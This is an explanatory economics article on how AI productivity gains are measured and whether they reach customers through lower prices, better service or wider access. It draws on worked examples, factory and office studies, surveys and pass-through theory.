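# Do AI efficiency gains benefit the people who use services, and how are the gains measured?

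## How can an efficiency gain reach the people who use a service?

An efficiency gain occurs when an organisation produces more from the same labour, equipment and materials, or uses less of them to produce the same amount. Some factories, offices and clinics now get such gains from artificial intelligence (AI), particularly machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules. The people who use a service may then pay less, wait less or get something better, or they may notice no change while the gain goes to staff, owners or suppliers.

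A hypothetical translation office illustrates the possibilities. Each week it translates 100 documents in 100 paid hours, at $40 an hour, and spends another $1,000 on rent and equipment. Customers pay $60 a document, so the office takes in $6,000 and the owner keeps $1,000 as profit. The office then subscribes, for $200 a week, to an AI system that drafts each translation for a human to correct, and the same 100 documents now take 70 hours.

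A saving of that size is plausible, though real results vary widely even within one trade. In *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019), professionals translating banking and finance texts from German into French worked 60% faster when they had machine drafts, which cut their time by about 37%. From German into Italian, they worked only 9% faster. Quality did not suffer in either case. *CHORUS* (2026) describes a newer tool for professional translators that cut completion time by 33.8% compared with a chat-style AI system, so the figure doesn't measure the gain over unaided work.

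### The basic terms

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the official American handbook on the subject, defines labour productivity as real output per hour worked. If an office produces the same number of documents in 30% fewer hours, its output rises from 1 document an hour to 1.43, an increase of 43%. Two studies could therefore report the same gain differently, one as a 30% cut in hours and the other as a 43% rise in productivity.

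Total factor productivity compares output with all inputs combined (labour, capital, energy, materials and bought-in services). It is a stricter test than labour productivity, because an office can raise output per hour just by buying more equipment. In this example, the inputs cost $5,000 before and $4,000 after, including the subscription, with wage rates and other input prices unchanged. Producing the same output with a fifth less input raises total factor productivity by 25%, compared with the 43% rise for labour alone.

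Unit cost, which is total cost divided by output, has fallen from $50 a document to $40. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also tracks unit labour cost, which is hourly pay divided by labour productivity. In the office, this has fallen from $40 to $28. A pay rise would raise it again.

Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. Rent and the subscription stay the same when one more document arrives, so the office pays only $28 more, for 42 minutes of a translator's time. Marginal cost can be much lower for products that run without human involvement. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, points out that a trained AI model can often serve millions of users at minimal additional cost. The translation office's marginal cost is much higher than that because someone still has to check every page.

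Pass-through is the share of a change in cost that appears in the price. If an office's unit cost falls by $10 and it lowers its price by $4, pass-through is 40%. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to the office's efficiency, such as wage growth in other industries (the Baumol effect).

Consumer surplus is the value users get beyond what they pay. A customer who would have paid $90 for a translation but pays $60 has a surplus of $30. If the price falls to $50, the surplus rises to $40. Productivity figures leave this surplus out. The economist Avinash Collis stresses in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* that productivity and gross domestic product (GDP) measure production and are not meant to measure welfare. The gap between measured production and welfare is widest for free digital products.

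Access is whether people who need a service can get it, given its price, distance, waiting time and language. A patient who needs a hospital letter translated into Polish by tomorrow gains nothing from a $50 translation if the translation office has a two-week queue or doesn't offer Polish.

### Five places the thirty hours can go

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists several things a company can do with a productivity gain: raise wages, shorten hours, expand output and jobs, or cut staff and keep the surplus. A company can also lower its prices or improve its work. The table shows where the office's money goes under each choice, taken to its extreme.

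| Use of the gain | Documents | Paid hours | Price | Total wages | Profit | Documents per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | $60 | $4,000 | $1,000 | 1.00 |
| Lower price | 100 | 70 | $50 | $2,800 | $1,000 | 1.43 |
| More customers | 142 | 100 | $50 | $4,000 | $1,900 | 1.42 |
| Better work | 100 | 100 | $60 | $4,000 | $800 | 1.00 |
| Higher pay or shorter hours | 100 | 70 | $60 | $3,800 | $1,000 | 1.43 |
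| Profit | 100 | 70 | $60 | $2,800 | $2,000 | 1.43 |

At the lower price, customers get the whole $10 and save $1,000 in total. The owner is no better or worse off, and the translators have lost 30 hours of paid work.

Serving more customers keeps the translators busy, but the office needs 42 more orders. If customers were already queuing at the old price of $60, the office can fill those orders without lowering it. Otherwise it has to attract new orders, and the table is based on the assumption that a price of $50 would do so. Existing customers then save $10 each, and the office translates 42 documents that would otherwise have gone untranslated. Profit also rises, because each extra document brings in $50 and costs $28.

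A business might use the gain to improve its work, for example by having a second translator spend 18 minutes reading each document. Customers then get fewer errors at the same price. The owner pays for the AI subscription out of profit, so someone has to judge that the improvement will keep customers coming back.

Staff can take the gain in more than one way. Suppose four translators used to work 25 hours each for $1,000. If the whole saving goes to them, they can each work 17.5 hours for $950, which is almost the same money for much less time. Or the office can dismiss one of them and pay the other three $1,267 each for slightly over 23 hours. Total wages are the same in both cases, so average pay would not show the fourth translator's loss.

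If the owner cuts the hours and holds the price, profit doubles and customers gain nothing. Real firms mix these choices. The last column shows that labour productivity is a poor guide to which choices a firm made. It is practically the same whether customers, staff or the owner gained, and it is unchanged where the office spent the hours on quality.

Economists do have a method for tracing the split. Boussemart, Leleu and Mensah (2014), in *Generation and Distribution of Total Factor Productivity Gains in US Industries*, used surplus accounting, which starts from the fact that a firm can only hand out what it has gained. In symbols, with p and y for the prices and quantities of outputs, w and x for those of inputs, and Δ for a change:

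Σ pΔy − Σ wΔx = −Σ yΔp + Σ xΔw

The left side is the productivity gain, which is extra output minus extra input, both valued at the old prices. The right side is the sum of what customers gain from price cuts and what workers, suppliers and owners gain from higher payments, calculated at the new quantities. The owner's profit counts as the payment for one more input. For the office that cut its price, the left side is 30 hours saved at $40, less the $200 subscription, or $1,000. The right side is $10 off each of 100 documents, also $1,000. For the office that expanded, 42 extra documents at $60, less the subscription, make $2,320, of which customers receive $1,420 and the owner $900. If the AI supplier raised its fee by $500, that increase would also count on the right side, as a gain to the supplier.

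Boussemart and colleagues applied the method to 63 American industries from 1987 to 2011. They found that 51% of the accumulated surplus went to employees, chiefly top earners, 38% to firms' profitability, and 11.5% to suppliers of materials and services. Customers as a group had a net loss. This aggregate result needs careful interpretation because the researchers measured every price relative to a general price index. If all prices fell together, the fall would register as higher real pay and profit, not as a gain to customers.

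In industries where productivity grew fast, customers and firms gained most, through falling prices and rising profits. Prices rose in industries where productivity stagnated or fell. Pay in an industry did not follow that industry's own productivity gains. IÉSEG, the French business school where two of the economists teach, reports in its account of the research, *Who profits from productivity gains?*, that customers received 94% of the gains in the car industry and employees 4%.

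Collis cites an estimate that is much more favourable to consumers. In 2004, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that consumers received 97% of the welfare gains from innovation in the twentieth century and firms received 3%. His estimate covers the total value that new technology created, while surplus accounting tracks relative prices from year to year. Neither method predicts what a particular firm will do with a particular AI tool.

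### Benefit and transfer

A social benefit is more value from the same resources. A transfer moves value from one party to another. If the translation office had cut its price from $60 to $50 without buying any AI, its 100 customers would be $1,000 better off in total and its owner $1,000 worse off. *Coarse Personalization* (2022) points out that a larger discount helps the customer by the same amount it costs the firm, so on its own it doesn't change total surplus, the sum of what buyers and sellers gain.

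Price cuts can still create value by attracting purchases that would not otherwise happen. Someone who values a translation at $55 will not buy it at $60 but will at $50. With AI, the extra translation costs the office $28 to produce, so the purchase creates $27 of new value, $5 for the customer and $22 for the office.

Most real changes both create some new benefit and transfer some existing benefit from one group to another. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) simulated a market with two sellers and AI systems buying on consumers' behalf, and compared a "disclosure" set-up with a "calculator" set-up. Under disclosure, consumers were better off by 20.14 units and sellers' profits were 14.51 lower, so the total was only 5.64 higher after rounding. The consumer figure alone would overstate the social benefit by a factor of more than three, and the total alone would not show how much sellers lost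 to consumers.

The same test applies to the owner who kept the gain. The AI has freed 30 hours of skilled work. If the translators quickly find other work at $40 an hour, they lose nothing and society gets whatever they now produce, so the owner's extra $1,000 reflects a real benefit even though no customer saw a lower price. If they find no work, they lose $1,200, of which $1,000 goes to the owner and $200 to the AI supplier, so the gain is a transfer apart from the value of the translators' free time. The size of the benefit therefore depends partly on what happens outside the office, which a study of the office cannot measure.

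An overall benefit can also leave some people worse off. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace lose unless they are compensated. The total gains exceed their losses, so taxes on the incomes from AI production could in principle compensate them and leave nobody worse off.

### From spending to real output

National statisticians usually can't count documents, as the example has so far, because they have records of spending instead. To get real output, the quantity produced with price changes removed, they divide spending by a price index. The index measures how the price of a fixed product or basket has changed from a reference year set at 100. *Estimating Methods*, the Bureau of Economic Analysis handbook behind America's GDP figures, gives a simple case in which spending is $14 and the index is 112, so real output is $14 ÷ 1.12, or $12.50.

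With one product, the calculation is simple. If people buy ten apples at $0.20 each one year and twenty at $0.25 the next, spending rises 150%, from $2 to $5, while the price rises 25% and the quantity 100%. With several products, the growth in quantity depends on which year's prices serve as weights. In the same handbook, purchases of oranges fall from 30 to 20 while their price doubles from $0.10 to $0.20. Total fruit output then grows by 20% at the first year's prices and by 6% at the second year's. The bureau takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives growth of 12.7%.

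When the translation office cuts its price to $50, spending drops from $6,000 to $5,000 and the price index drops to 83.3. Dividing $5,000 by 0.833 gives $6,000, so real output is correctly shown as unchanged. If the statistician missed the price cut and left the index at 100, the office's output would appear to have fallen by a sixth.

Quality gains are harder to measure. When the office spends its 30 hours on a second reader, the price stays at $60, the index at 100 and real output at $6,000, so the statistics show no improvement. If other offices charge 10% more for documents that two people have read, a statistician could treat the new product as 10% more translation for the same money, lower the index to 90.9 and calculate real output of $6,600. This is called a quality adjustment. The hedonic method is a version that uses market prices to estimate what each feature is worth. It needs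 a lot of data and assumes that a feature's effect on price matches its value to buyers. If an office instead uses AI to produce worse translations at the old price, an unadjusted index makes its output look too large.

British telecommunications is an example of how large the mistake can be. Data use in the UK grew by nearly 2,300% between 2010 and 2017, yet the industry's measured real value added fell by 8% between 2010 and 2016. In *A Comparison of Deflators for Telecommunications Services Output*, Abdirahman, Coyle and colleagues (2020) traced most of the mismatch to the official price index, which showed prices rising 3% from 2010 to 2017. Their alternative indices showed a fall of between 37% and 96%. The range is wide because there is disagreement over whether a phone company sells calls, texts and broadband as separate services or simply sells data.

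The old telecoms index left out mobile data altogether, according to Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS). After the agency added broadband and mobile data, its estimate of growth in the industry's output per hour between 1997 and 2018 rose from 5.7% to over 25% a year (ONS, 2021). Estimated growth for the whole economy barely changed, partly because other industries use telecoms as an input. Once statisticians recognised that banks and law firms were buying far more telecoms services, those firms' own contribution looked smaller.

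The ONS publishes a British price index for translation as part of its *SPPI*, which tracks the prices businesses charge for services. How accurately any such index reflects the effects of AI depends on how well it measures changes in the work as well as in the price. Price indexes are still routinely revised, and ONS (2025) reported changes to more than 200 of those used in the national accounts.

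Any claim that AI has made a service more efficient raises several questions. Did the cost per unit fall after including the cost of the AI? How much of the saving, if any, went to lower prices? Did the service reach more people, including any who used to go without? Did quality improve or decline? Who kept any saving that did not reach users?

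## How large are the gains where AI is put to work?

AI at first made American factories less efficient, on average. In office work, customer-support staff, programmers and accountants have all got more done with AI, but researchers who study whole workforces or firms find much smaller gains.

### The early loss in factories

The most detailed evidence on factories comes from two surveys that economists designed with the US Census Bureau. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used them to study how productivity changed as manufacturers adopted AI. A mandatory survey supplied data on about 28,500 plants in 2021. The other survey covered about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2017. The researchers linked it to production records for 2012 and 2017 and tracked the same firms' growth up to 2021.

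The 2021 questionnaire defined AI as a machine-based system that learns about its surroundings and then predicts, recommends or decides, to meet goals that people set. Because plant managers might overlook AI inside software they had bought, the survey asked whether the plant relied on AI for any of six functions, including quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting, and also asked about particular technologies, such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots. Managers reported older statistical forecasting separately, and 65% of plants used it. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so the results concern industrial machine learning and not chatbots.

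Only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, and about 8% of production relied on it, according to McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*. Of the managers who explained what had held them back, 43% named cost and 28% said they could find no use for it.

The researchers combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use and reported the effect of raising that index by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely plants differ from the average. Their figures therefore compare heavier with lighter use and don't measure the effect of adopting AI.

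The effect of AI is hard to measure because large, modern plants are more likely to adopt it. Before adjustments, plants one standard deviation higher on the index had about 10% more value added, which is sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. That advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for size and industry, and became a small disadvantage when they also adjusted for management, workers' education and equipment. They then tried two other methods.

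| Comparison | Effect of one standard deviation more AI on total factor productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants with more and less AI in 2021, adjusted for other differences | −1.3% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017, assuming none used AI in 2012 | about −2% |
| Plants with and without a reported shortage of AI expertise in 2021 | −44% |

The last figure comes from a method called instrumental variables, which requires something that leads some plants to use more AI but has no other effect on their productivity. The researchers used managers' answers on whether a lack of AI expertise had held their plant back. Plants that did not report a lack scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their value added per worker was about 6% lower. If AI accounts for all of that difference, increasing AI use by a full standard deviation, which is 12 times as much, would more than halve labour productivity.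 Total factor productivity, which also takes equipment into account, would fall by 44%.

Multiplying by 12 makes the estimate fragile, because any other difference between the two groups of plants, even a small one, is multiplied too. McElheran and colleagues checked for this in workshops that make custom products and in firms with a single plant, where expertise made no difference to AI use. It made no difference to productivity either, which supports the method but doesn't prove it. The estimate also applies only to plants where AI use depended on expertise. The researchers calculate that these were only about 3% of plants, and they were much less digitised than average. The estimated loss of profit at these plants was about $11 million, as much as an average plant earns. A loss of 1% or 2% is a better guide to the typical manufacturer.

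All three comparisons measure output in dollars, so a plant that passed its savings on to customers through lower prices would look less productive than it was. The study has no price data to correct for this.

### Signs of real disruption

Economists call an early dip followed by a recovery a J-curve. The dip can look larger than it is because statistics often miss investment in training and new ways of working. McElheran and colleagues argue that the factories' losses were mostly real, since the disruption also appeared in their inventories, machinery and staffing.

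Work-in-progress inventory, the half-finished goods awaiting the next stage of production, rose by an extra $2.9 million for each standard deviation of AI use. Many American manufacturers try to keep these stocks low because large ones tie up money and hide faults. Price cuts could lower measured productivity, but they would not increase these stocks. Plants also acquired more industrial robots and cut their workforces by around 43%. These estimates rely on the same expertise method, so they describe the same small group of plants, and the direction of each change is more reliable than its size.

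McElheran and colleagues suggest how such losses could arise. An AI system that learns by trial and error may test machine settings that reduce the factory's output. Managers who don't yet trust the system may keep the old production line running as a backup. If AI speeds up one stage of production, the next may need new machinery to keep pace.

Losses were largest at older plants. The expertise method gives a loss of 68% for plants more than 25 years old, while younger plants had no clear loss. The firm data show a similar pattern, and the estimates imply that AI's effect turned from positive to negative at a firm age of about 13 years. Firms trying to enter new markets lost less than others. Firms with several plants also offset some of their losses, because AI at one plant seemed to raise productivity at the others.

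The older plants lost productivity partly because they gave up management habits that had worked. Fewer of their ordinary employees reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. In December 2025, McElheran and colleagues attributed roughly half of the older plants' productivity loss to this change. In April, the abstract of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) had put the share at about a third. The difference may come only from how the share was calculated. Dividing the percentage losses in the December estimates (32 by 68) gives 47%, but dividing the logarithms from which those percentages come gives 35%. Logarithms are the better basis because successive percentage losses multiply rather than add.

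MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, an article about an earlier version, puts the largest estimated loss at around 60 percentage points. The December estimate is 0.587 in logarithms, or 44%, so a similar conversion may explain the discrepancy. The researchers have also become more cautious about causation. In the April abstract, they promised "causal evidence" of a J-curve. In December, they wrote that they did not aim for definitive causal estimates, although they still concluded that AI causes short-run losses.

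### How far the factories recovered

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. For each extra standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by 0.8% more over that period, revenue by 0.5% more and labour productivity by 0.3% more. Employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5% over the same period. Among young manufacturers, the extra growth in labour productivity was about 2%.

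For the average firm, this recovery is small compared with the earlier loss of about 2%. The two figures measure output somewhat differently, but they give little reason to think that the typical early adopter was ahead by 2021. The growth figures also probably overstate AI's benefits because they leave out firms that closed, and McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that some of this bias remains. They also could not identify when the gains overtake the losses, because they did not know what year each firm adopted AI.

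### Larger gains in offices

The gains from AI have appeared much sooner in office work, where a chatbot needs no new production line. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reviews the field evidence. The best-known of these studies, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed customer-support staff at a large American company that introduced an AI assistant before ChatGPT was released. Staff with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. Far fewer of the newer staff left their jobs.

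A 15% rise in issues resolved per hour means that each issue takes 13% less staff time. Customer satisfaction stayed about the same, which suggests that faster work did not harm the service, but also that customers did not notice much improvement.

Fruits and Stout describe similar gains elsewhere. In three field experiments with nearly 5,000 software developers, those with an AI coding tool completed 26% more tasks a week. Accountants who used AI supported 18% more clients a week than those who didn't, and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Clients benefit directly from the earlier accounts, whatever happens to the fee. But the client comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because accountants who choose to use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

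AI can also make work worse. In another experiment, consultants using GPT-4, a 2023 model, did better than colleagues without it on tasks the model could handle. They did worse on tasks slightly beyond its abilities because they trusted its plausible but wrong answers.

### Three per cent of working hours in Denmark

Experiments usually take place where AI is likely to help. For a broader view, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The respondents worked in 11 occupations in which chatbots can do some of the tasks, including law, teaching, accounting and software development. Chatbot users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, according to *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). The updated version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), rounds this to 3%.

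The figure is so low partly because many people use chatbots only occasionally. Humlum and Vestergaard multiplied the time each person saved on a day of use by how often that person used a chatbot. Someone who saves 37.5 minutes once a week averages 7.5 minutes per working day, or 1.6% of an eight-hour day. Even where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied one and trained staff to use it, only 28% of workers used one daily. Savings also varied by occupation, from 0.7% of hours for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals.

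Among users who saved time, 85% spent some of it on other tasks and about 30% did more of the same task. Fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of the other work exists only because of AI, such as teachers detecting homework that pupils have generated with chatbots. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work of this kind. It uses up part of the time saved without giving pupils anything new.

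Very little of the gain reached workers' pay. In the 2025 version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains turned into higher earnings. For someone who saves 3% of their hours, that would be a pay rise of 0.1% to 0.2%. The main text of the 2026 version doesn't repeat this estimate. In that version, they used official records up to December 2024 to compare users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch (a difference-in-differences design). They found no measurable effect on pay or recorded hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2%.

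If users save 3% of their hours, as much as two-thirds of the gain could reach their pay without exceeding that limit. The true share seems far lower, since 97.7% of chatbot users said the tools had not affected their earnings. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who changed occupation than for other employed Danes, but these users were too few to move the average, and people often change jobs for better pay anyway.

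If the time saved did not raise staff pay and mostly did not become leisure, employers got more work from the same payroll. Customers may have benefited. More than half of chatbot users said the quality of their work had improved, and a lawyer or teacher with more time for other tasks may serve people better. But the study does not measure these workplaces' services or prices, so the size of any benefit to customers is unknown.

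### More capable tools

These studies describe older tools. The factories used pre-2022 machine learning, the support staff had an assistant that predated ChatGPT, and the Danes were surveyed about the chatbots of 2024. An experiment with 300 professional translators gives some idea of what better models add. Fruits and Stout report that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model cut translation time by 12.3%, raised the translators' earnings per minute by 16.1%, and improved quality. Less skilled translators gained about four times as much as more skilled ones.

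Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, describes a 2026 study of 200 employees at an American technology company. Like the Danes, they saved time on individual tasks, but they put much of it into other work, took fewer breaks and mostly ended up working longer. Longer hours may raise a company's output without raising its output per hour.

### What executives report and what revenue implies

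More recent figures for whole firms come from a survey of American finance executives between November 2025 and January 2026. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), published through the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in March, gives the first results. Executives said that AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025, but their estimates of how AI had changed their firm's revenue and number of employees implied a much smaller gain.

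A revised version, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), covers 734 executives. It calculates the implied gain as the percentage change in revenue due to AI minus the percentage change in employment due to AI. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 1% and cut its staff by 0.5%, revenue per worker would rise by about 1.5%. The implied gain averaged 0.6% in 2025, a third of the gain executives reported directly.

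Both figures come from executives' answers rather than company accounts, although Bove's article presents the smaller one as something the researchers could measure. Executives estimated how much of their revenue was due to AI by choosing ranges such as "1 to 5%", which the researchers converted to a midpoint. The comparison therefore shows that executives' answers are hard to reconcile with one another, but not which answer is right.

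Baslandze and colleagues think much of the difference is a delay. Staff may finish tasks faster while the firm is still experimenting and learning, with the extra revenue coming later. As evidence, they note that the implied gain executives expected for 2026 was 1.8%, the same as the gain the executives reported for 2025. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, so optimism could also explain it. Humlum and Vestergaard similarly raise the possibility that workers overestimate how much time chatbots save them.

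Revenue can also understate gains that go to customers. When the translation office in the earlier example cut its price to $50, its output per hour rose by 43% but its revenue per hour rose by only 19%, from $60 to about $71. The difference is money that customers kept. Better work at an unchanged price does not show up in revenue either. Conversely, a firm that uses AI to charge more for the same service will appear more productive even though it has only taken more money from its customers.

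Price cuts are unlikely to explain much of the difference in this survey, because executives saw little effect of AI on their costs. They also expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. The firms with the largest implied gains tended to have invested in AI to improve their products or reach more customers, while investing to cut labour costs had no clear link with higher productivity. Most of the surveyed firms therefore had little cost saving to pass on by early 2026, and any benefit to their customers by then is more likely to have come through better products and service than through lower prices.

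## Do firms' savings make services cheaper?

A firm that saves money with AI will lower its prices only if that is profitable or a regulator requires it. Prices also depend on productivity in other industries, because that productivity affects the wages every employer has to match.

### How competition divides a saving

Suppose preparing a simple tax return costs $12 in staff time, and AI reduces this marginal cost to $9. Nobody in town would pay $30, but every $1 off that price brings in 100 customers.

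If there is only one firm, its most profitable price before AI is $21. It serves 900 customers, earns $9 on each and makes $8,100. With AI, it makes $10,800 if it keeps that price, and the same if it cuts it by the full $3 it saves per customer and serves 1,200 customers. It makes the most, $11,025, by charging $19.50 and serving 1,050 customers. Even a monopolist that cares only about profit therefore passes on half of this saving.

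With several identical firms, the result depends on how they compete. A standard model, named after the French economist Augustin Cournot, assumes that each firm decides how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given. If demand follows a straight line, P = a − bQ, where P is the price and Q is total sales, a firm selling q at marginal cost c maximises its profit when P − bq = c. Adding this up over n firms gives:

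P = (a + nc) / (n + 1)

If costs fall by $1 at all n firms, the price falls by n/(n + 1) dollars. If they fall by $1 at only one firm, the price falls by 1/(n + 1) dollars.

| Firms | Price before AI | Price after all save $3 | Price cut | Price cut if only one firm saves $3 | Customers' share of the total gain when all save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21.00 | $19.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 | 33% |
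| 2 | $18.00 | $16.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | $13.64 | $10.91 | $2.73 | $0.27 | 83% |

The last column is lower than the pass-through rate because firms also profit from the extra customers that a lower price attracts.

Competition makes firms pass on more of a saving they all share, but less of a saving that only one of them has. In a town with ten firms, the first to adopt AI barely changes the market price. It keeps most of its saving and takes some customers from its rivals. Customers get most of the benefit only when the other nine make the same saving. An AI tool that any firm can rent should therefore lower prices more than one that a single firm keeps to itself.

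RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's former competition authority, reports some empirical support for this difference between shared and individual savings, but there is no clear evidence of its size. The review also found that firms may respond differently to rising and falling costs, but only in the short run.

A saving may also have to pass through several firms. If AI saves a medical laboratory $3 a test and the laboratory passes on half, the hospital that buys the test saves $1.50. If the hospital also passes on half, it charges 75 cents less.

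### Costs and demand

Economists know a good deal about pass-through from studying taxes, since a saving on each unit works like a cut in a tax on each unit. Weyl and Fabinger (2013), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, extended the theory of who bears a tax from perfectly competitive markets to those where firms have some control over prices. Ritz (2019), in *Does competition increase pass-through?*, gives a formula that also allows for rising costs:

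ρ = 1 / [1 + (ε − θ)η + θ(1 − ξ)]

In the formula, ρ is pass-through and θ is market power, which runs from 0 under perfect competition to 1 under monopoly and equals 1/n in the tax-return example. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%. The percentage rise in marginal cost when a firm produces 1% more is η, and ξ measures the curvature of demand. With constant marginal cost (η = 0) and a straight demand line (ξ = 0), the formula reduces to n/(n + 1).

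In services that are short of staff, each extra unit of output often costs more than the last. A clinic that wants to see more patients, for example, may have to pay overtime. If marginal cost rises 2% for each 1% rise in output, demand falls 2% for each 1% rise in price, and the demand curve is a straight line, firms pass on 20% of a saving under perfect competition and 25% under monopoly. Competition slightly reduces the share passed on in this case because competitive firms respond to a saving by expanding, which pushes their marginal cost back up.

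As a firm nears its capacity limit, the share of cost savings it passes on to customers falls toward zero. A fully booked clinic that saves money on supplies still can't treat more patients, so it has no reason to lower its fee. If AI saves clinicians' time, the clinic can see more patients, and the fee may fall as appointments become less scarce.

Pass-through can also exceed 100%. With some kinds of demand, a firm's most profitable price is always the same multiple of its marginal cost. If that multiple is 1.5, a $3 saving in marginal cost lowers the price by $4.50. In *Pass-through in a concentrated industry*, Miller, Osborne and Sheu (2017) studied the American cement industry, which has few producers, and found that changes in fuel costs changed prices by more than the costs themselves had changed. The number of competitors alone therefore doesn't reliably predict pass-through.

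All of these results concern marginal cost. If AI saves a firm $50,000 a year on bookkeeping regardless of how many customers the firm serves, its most profitable price does not change. Lower overheads may still bring prices down later by attracting new competitors.

### Regulators, insurers and pricing software

Where a regulator sets the price, its rules determine who gets the saving and when. Oxera, an economics consultancy, describes two extremes. Under cost-plus regulation, the regulator sets a company's revenue, often every year, to cover its costs and a reasonable return, so customers may receive as much as 100% of the saving. Under a pure price cap, the regulator fixes prices for several years, and the company keeps whatever it saves in that time. The cap gives the company a stronger reason to look for savings, but customers must wait until the next price review to share them.

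When a patient has health insurance, the insurer usually pays most of the bill. Suppose a patient pays $20 a visit and the insurer pays $130. If the clinic cuts its fee by $30, the patient still pays $20 and has no new reason to choose that clinic. The insurer saves $30, which reaches patients only if premiums fall or cover improves. The clinic's fee depends more on its negotiations with the insurer than on patients' choices. AI that writes medical notes can even raise bills.

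Firms may also leave a price alone because changing it is awkward. *Focal pricing constraints and pass through of input cost changes* (Arduini, 2026) includes such frictions among the influences on pass-through. For example, a firm that always charges $9.99 or $14.99 may not lower its price to pass on a saving of 20 cents.

Many firms let software set their prices, and this software may not compete as hard as the simple model assumes. Tadigotla (2026), in *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, simulated a market with two sellers whose programs learned by trial and error which prices earned most. When each seller's cost fell from 1.00 to 0.70, one program passed on 55.6% of the saving on average and the other 44.0%. In all 16 versions of the experiment, buyers did worse than they would have if each seller had chosen its best price given the other's. The programs were much simpler than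 commercial ones and could change prices only in steps of 0.15, so these percentages don't predict what real firms will do.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) summarises a 2025 study of real firms by Adams and colleagues, which used evidence from job advertisements. The study found that markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing tools. These firms' sales and employment also grew faster, so the tools may simply have appealed to firms that were already doing well.

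### Why care gets dearer when factories improve

Prices in one industry also depend on productivity in others. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen described this in the 1960s, in a study of the performing arts. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has risen along with everyone else's because otherwise few people could afford to become musicians.

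A lamp factory and a care home can illustrate the Baumol effect. In this simplified example, labour is the only cost, competition keeps prices equal to cost, and workers can move freely between the two, so both must pay the same wage. In an hour, a factory worker makes four lamps and a care worker provides one hour of care. Factory productivity then doubles to eight lamps an hour, and wages double with it.

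| | At first | Factory productivity doubles | Care productivity also rises 25% | Care productivity also doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $20 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Price of a lamp | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Price of an hour of care, in dollars | $20 | $40 | $32 | $20 |
| Price of an hour of care, in lamps | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Price of an hour of care, in hours of work | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

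After the factory improves, an hour of care is worth twice as many lamps, although the care itself has not changed and still takes an hour of work. General inflation does not explain the change, because an hour of care would still be worth eight lamps if wages stayed at $20 and lamps fell to $2.50 instead.

Wage earners can afford more care than before. A household that works 40 hours a week might at first buy 10 hours of care and 120 lamps. After the factory improves, it can buy 20 hours of care and 160 lamps. It gets more of both, although care now takes half its budget instead of a quarter. A pensioner with a fixed $200 a week is worse off, because that money now buys 5 hours of care instead of 10. A local authority whose budget doesn't keep up with wages has the same problem.

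If AI also makes care workers 25% more productive, for example by taking over their record-keeping, the same care takes fewer hours of work. Its price in lamps is still higher than it was at first, because the factory's productivity has risen by more. The relative price of care stops rising only when productivity grows as fast in care as in the factory. The care must also be as good as before, since a care home that uses AI to shorten its visits may make more visits per hour and still provide less care.

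Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, modelled the links between industries and found that an industry's initial exposure to AI had little correlation with its long-run growth in output. In their model, the same rise in overall productivity increased output twice as much when AI improved the industries that make consumer goods as when it improved those that make investment goods, such as machinery.

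### The historical record

Past technologies mostly benefited customers. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus examined American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators had kept most of the gains, profit margins should have widened as productivity grew. He estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of an innovation's value as extra profit, which then shrank by about a fifth each year as others caught up. Over the life of an innovation, their share was about 2.2%, slightly less than the 3% that Collis cites.

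This is an average over half a century and many kinds of innovation. It could be too low for AI if the leading firms keep their advantage for longer, because it depends heavily on how quickly the extra profit disappears.

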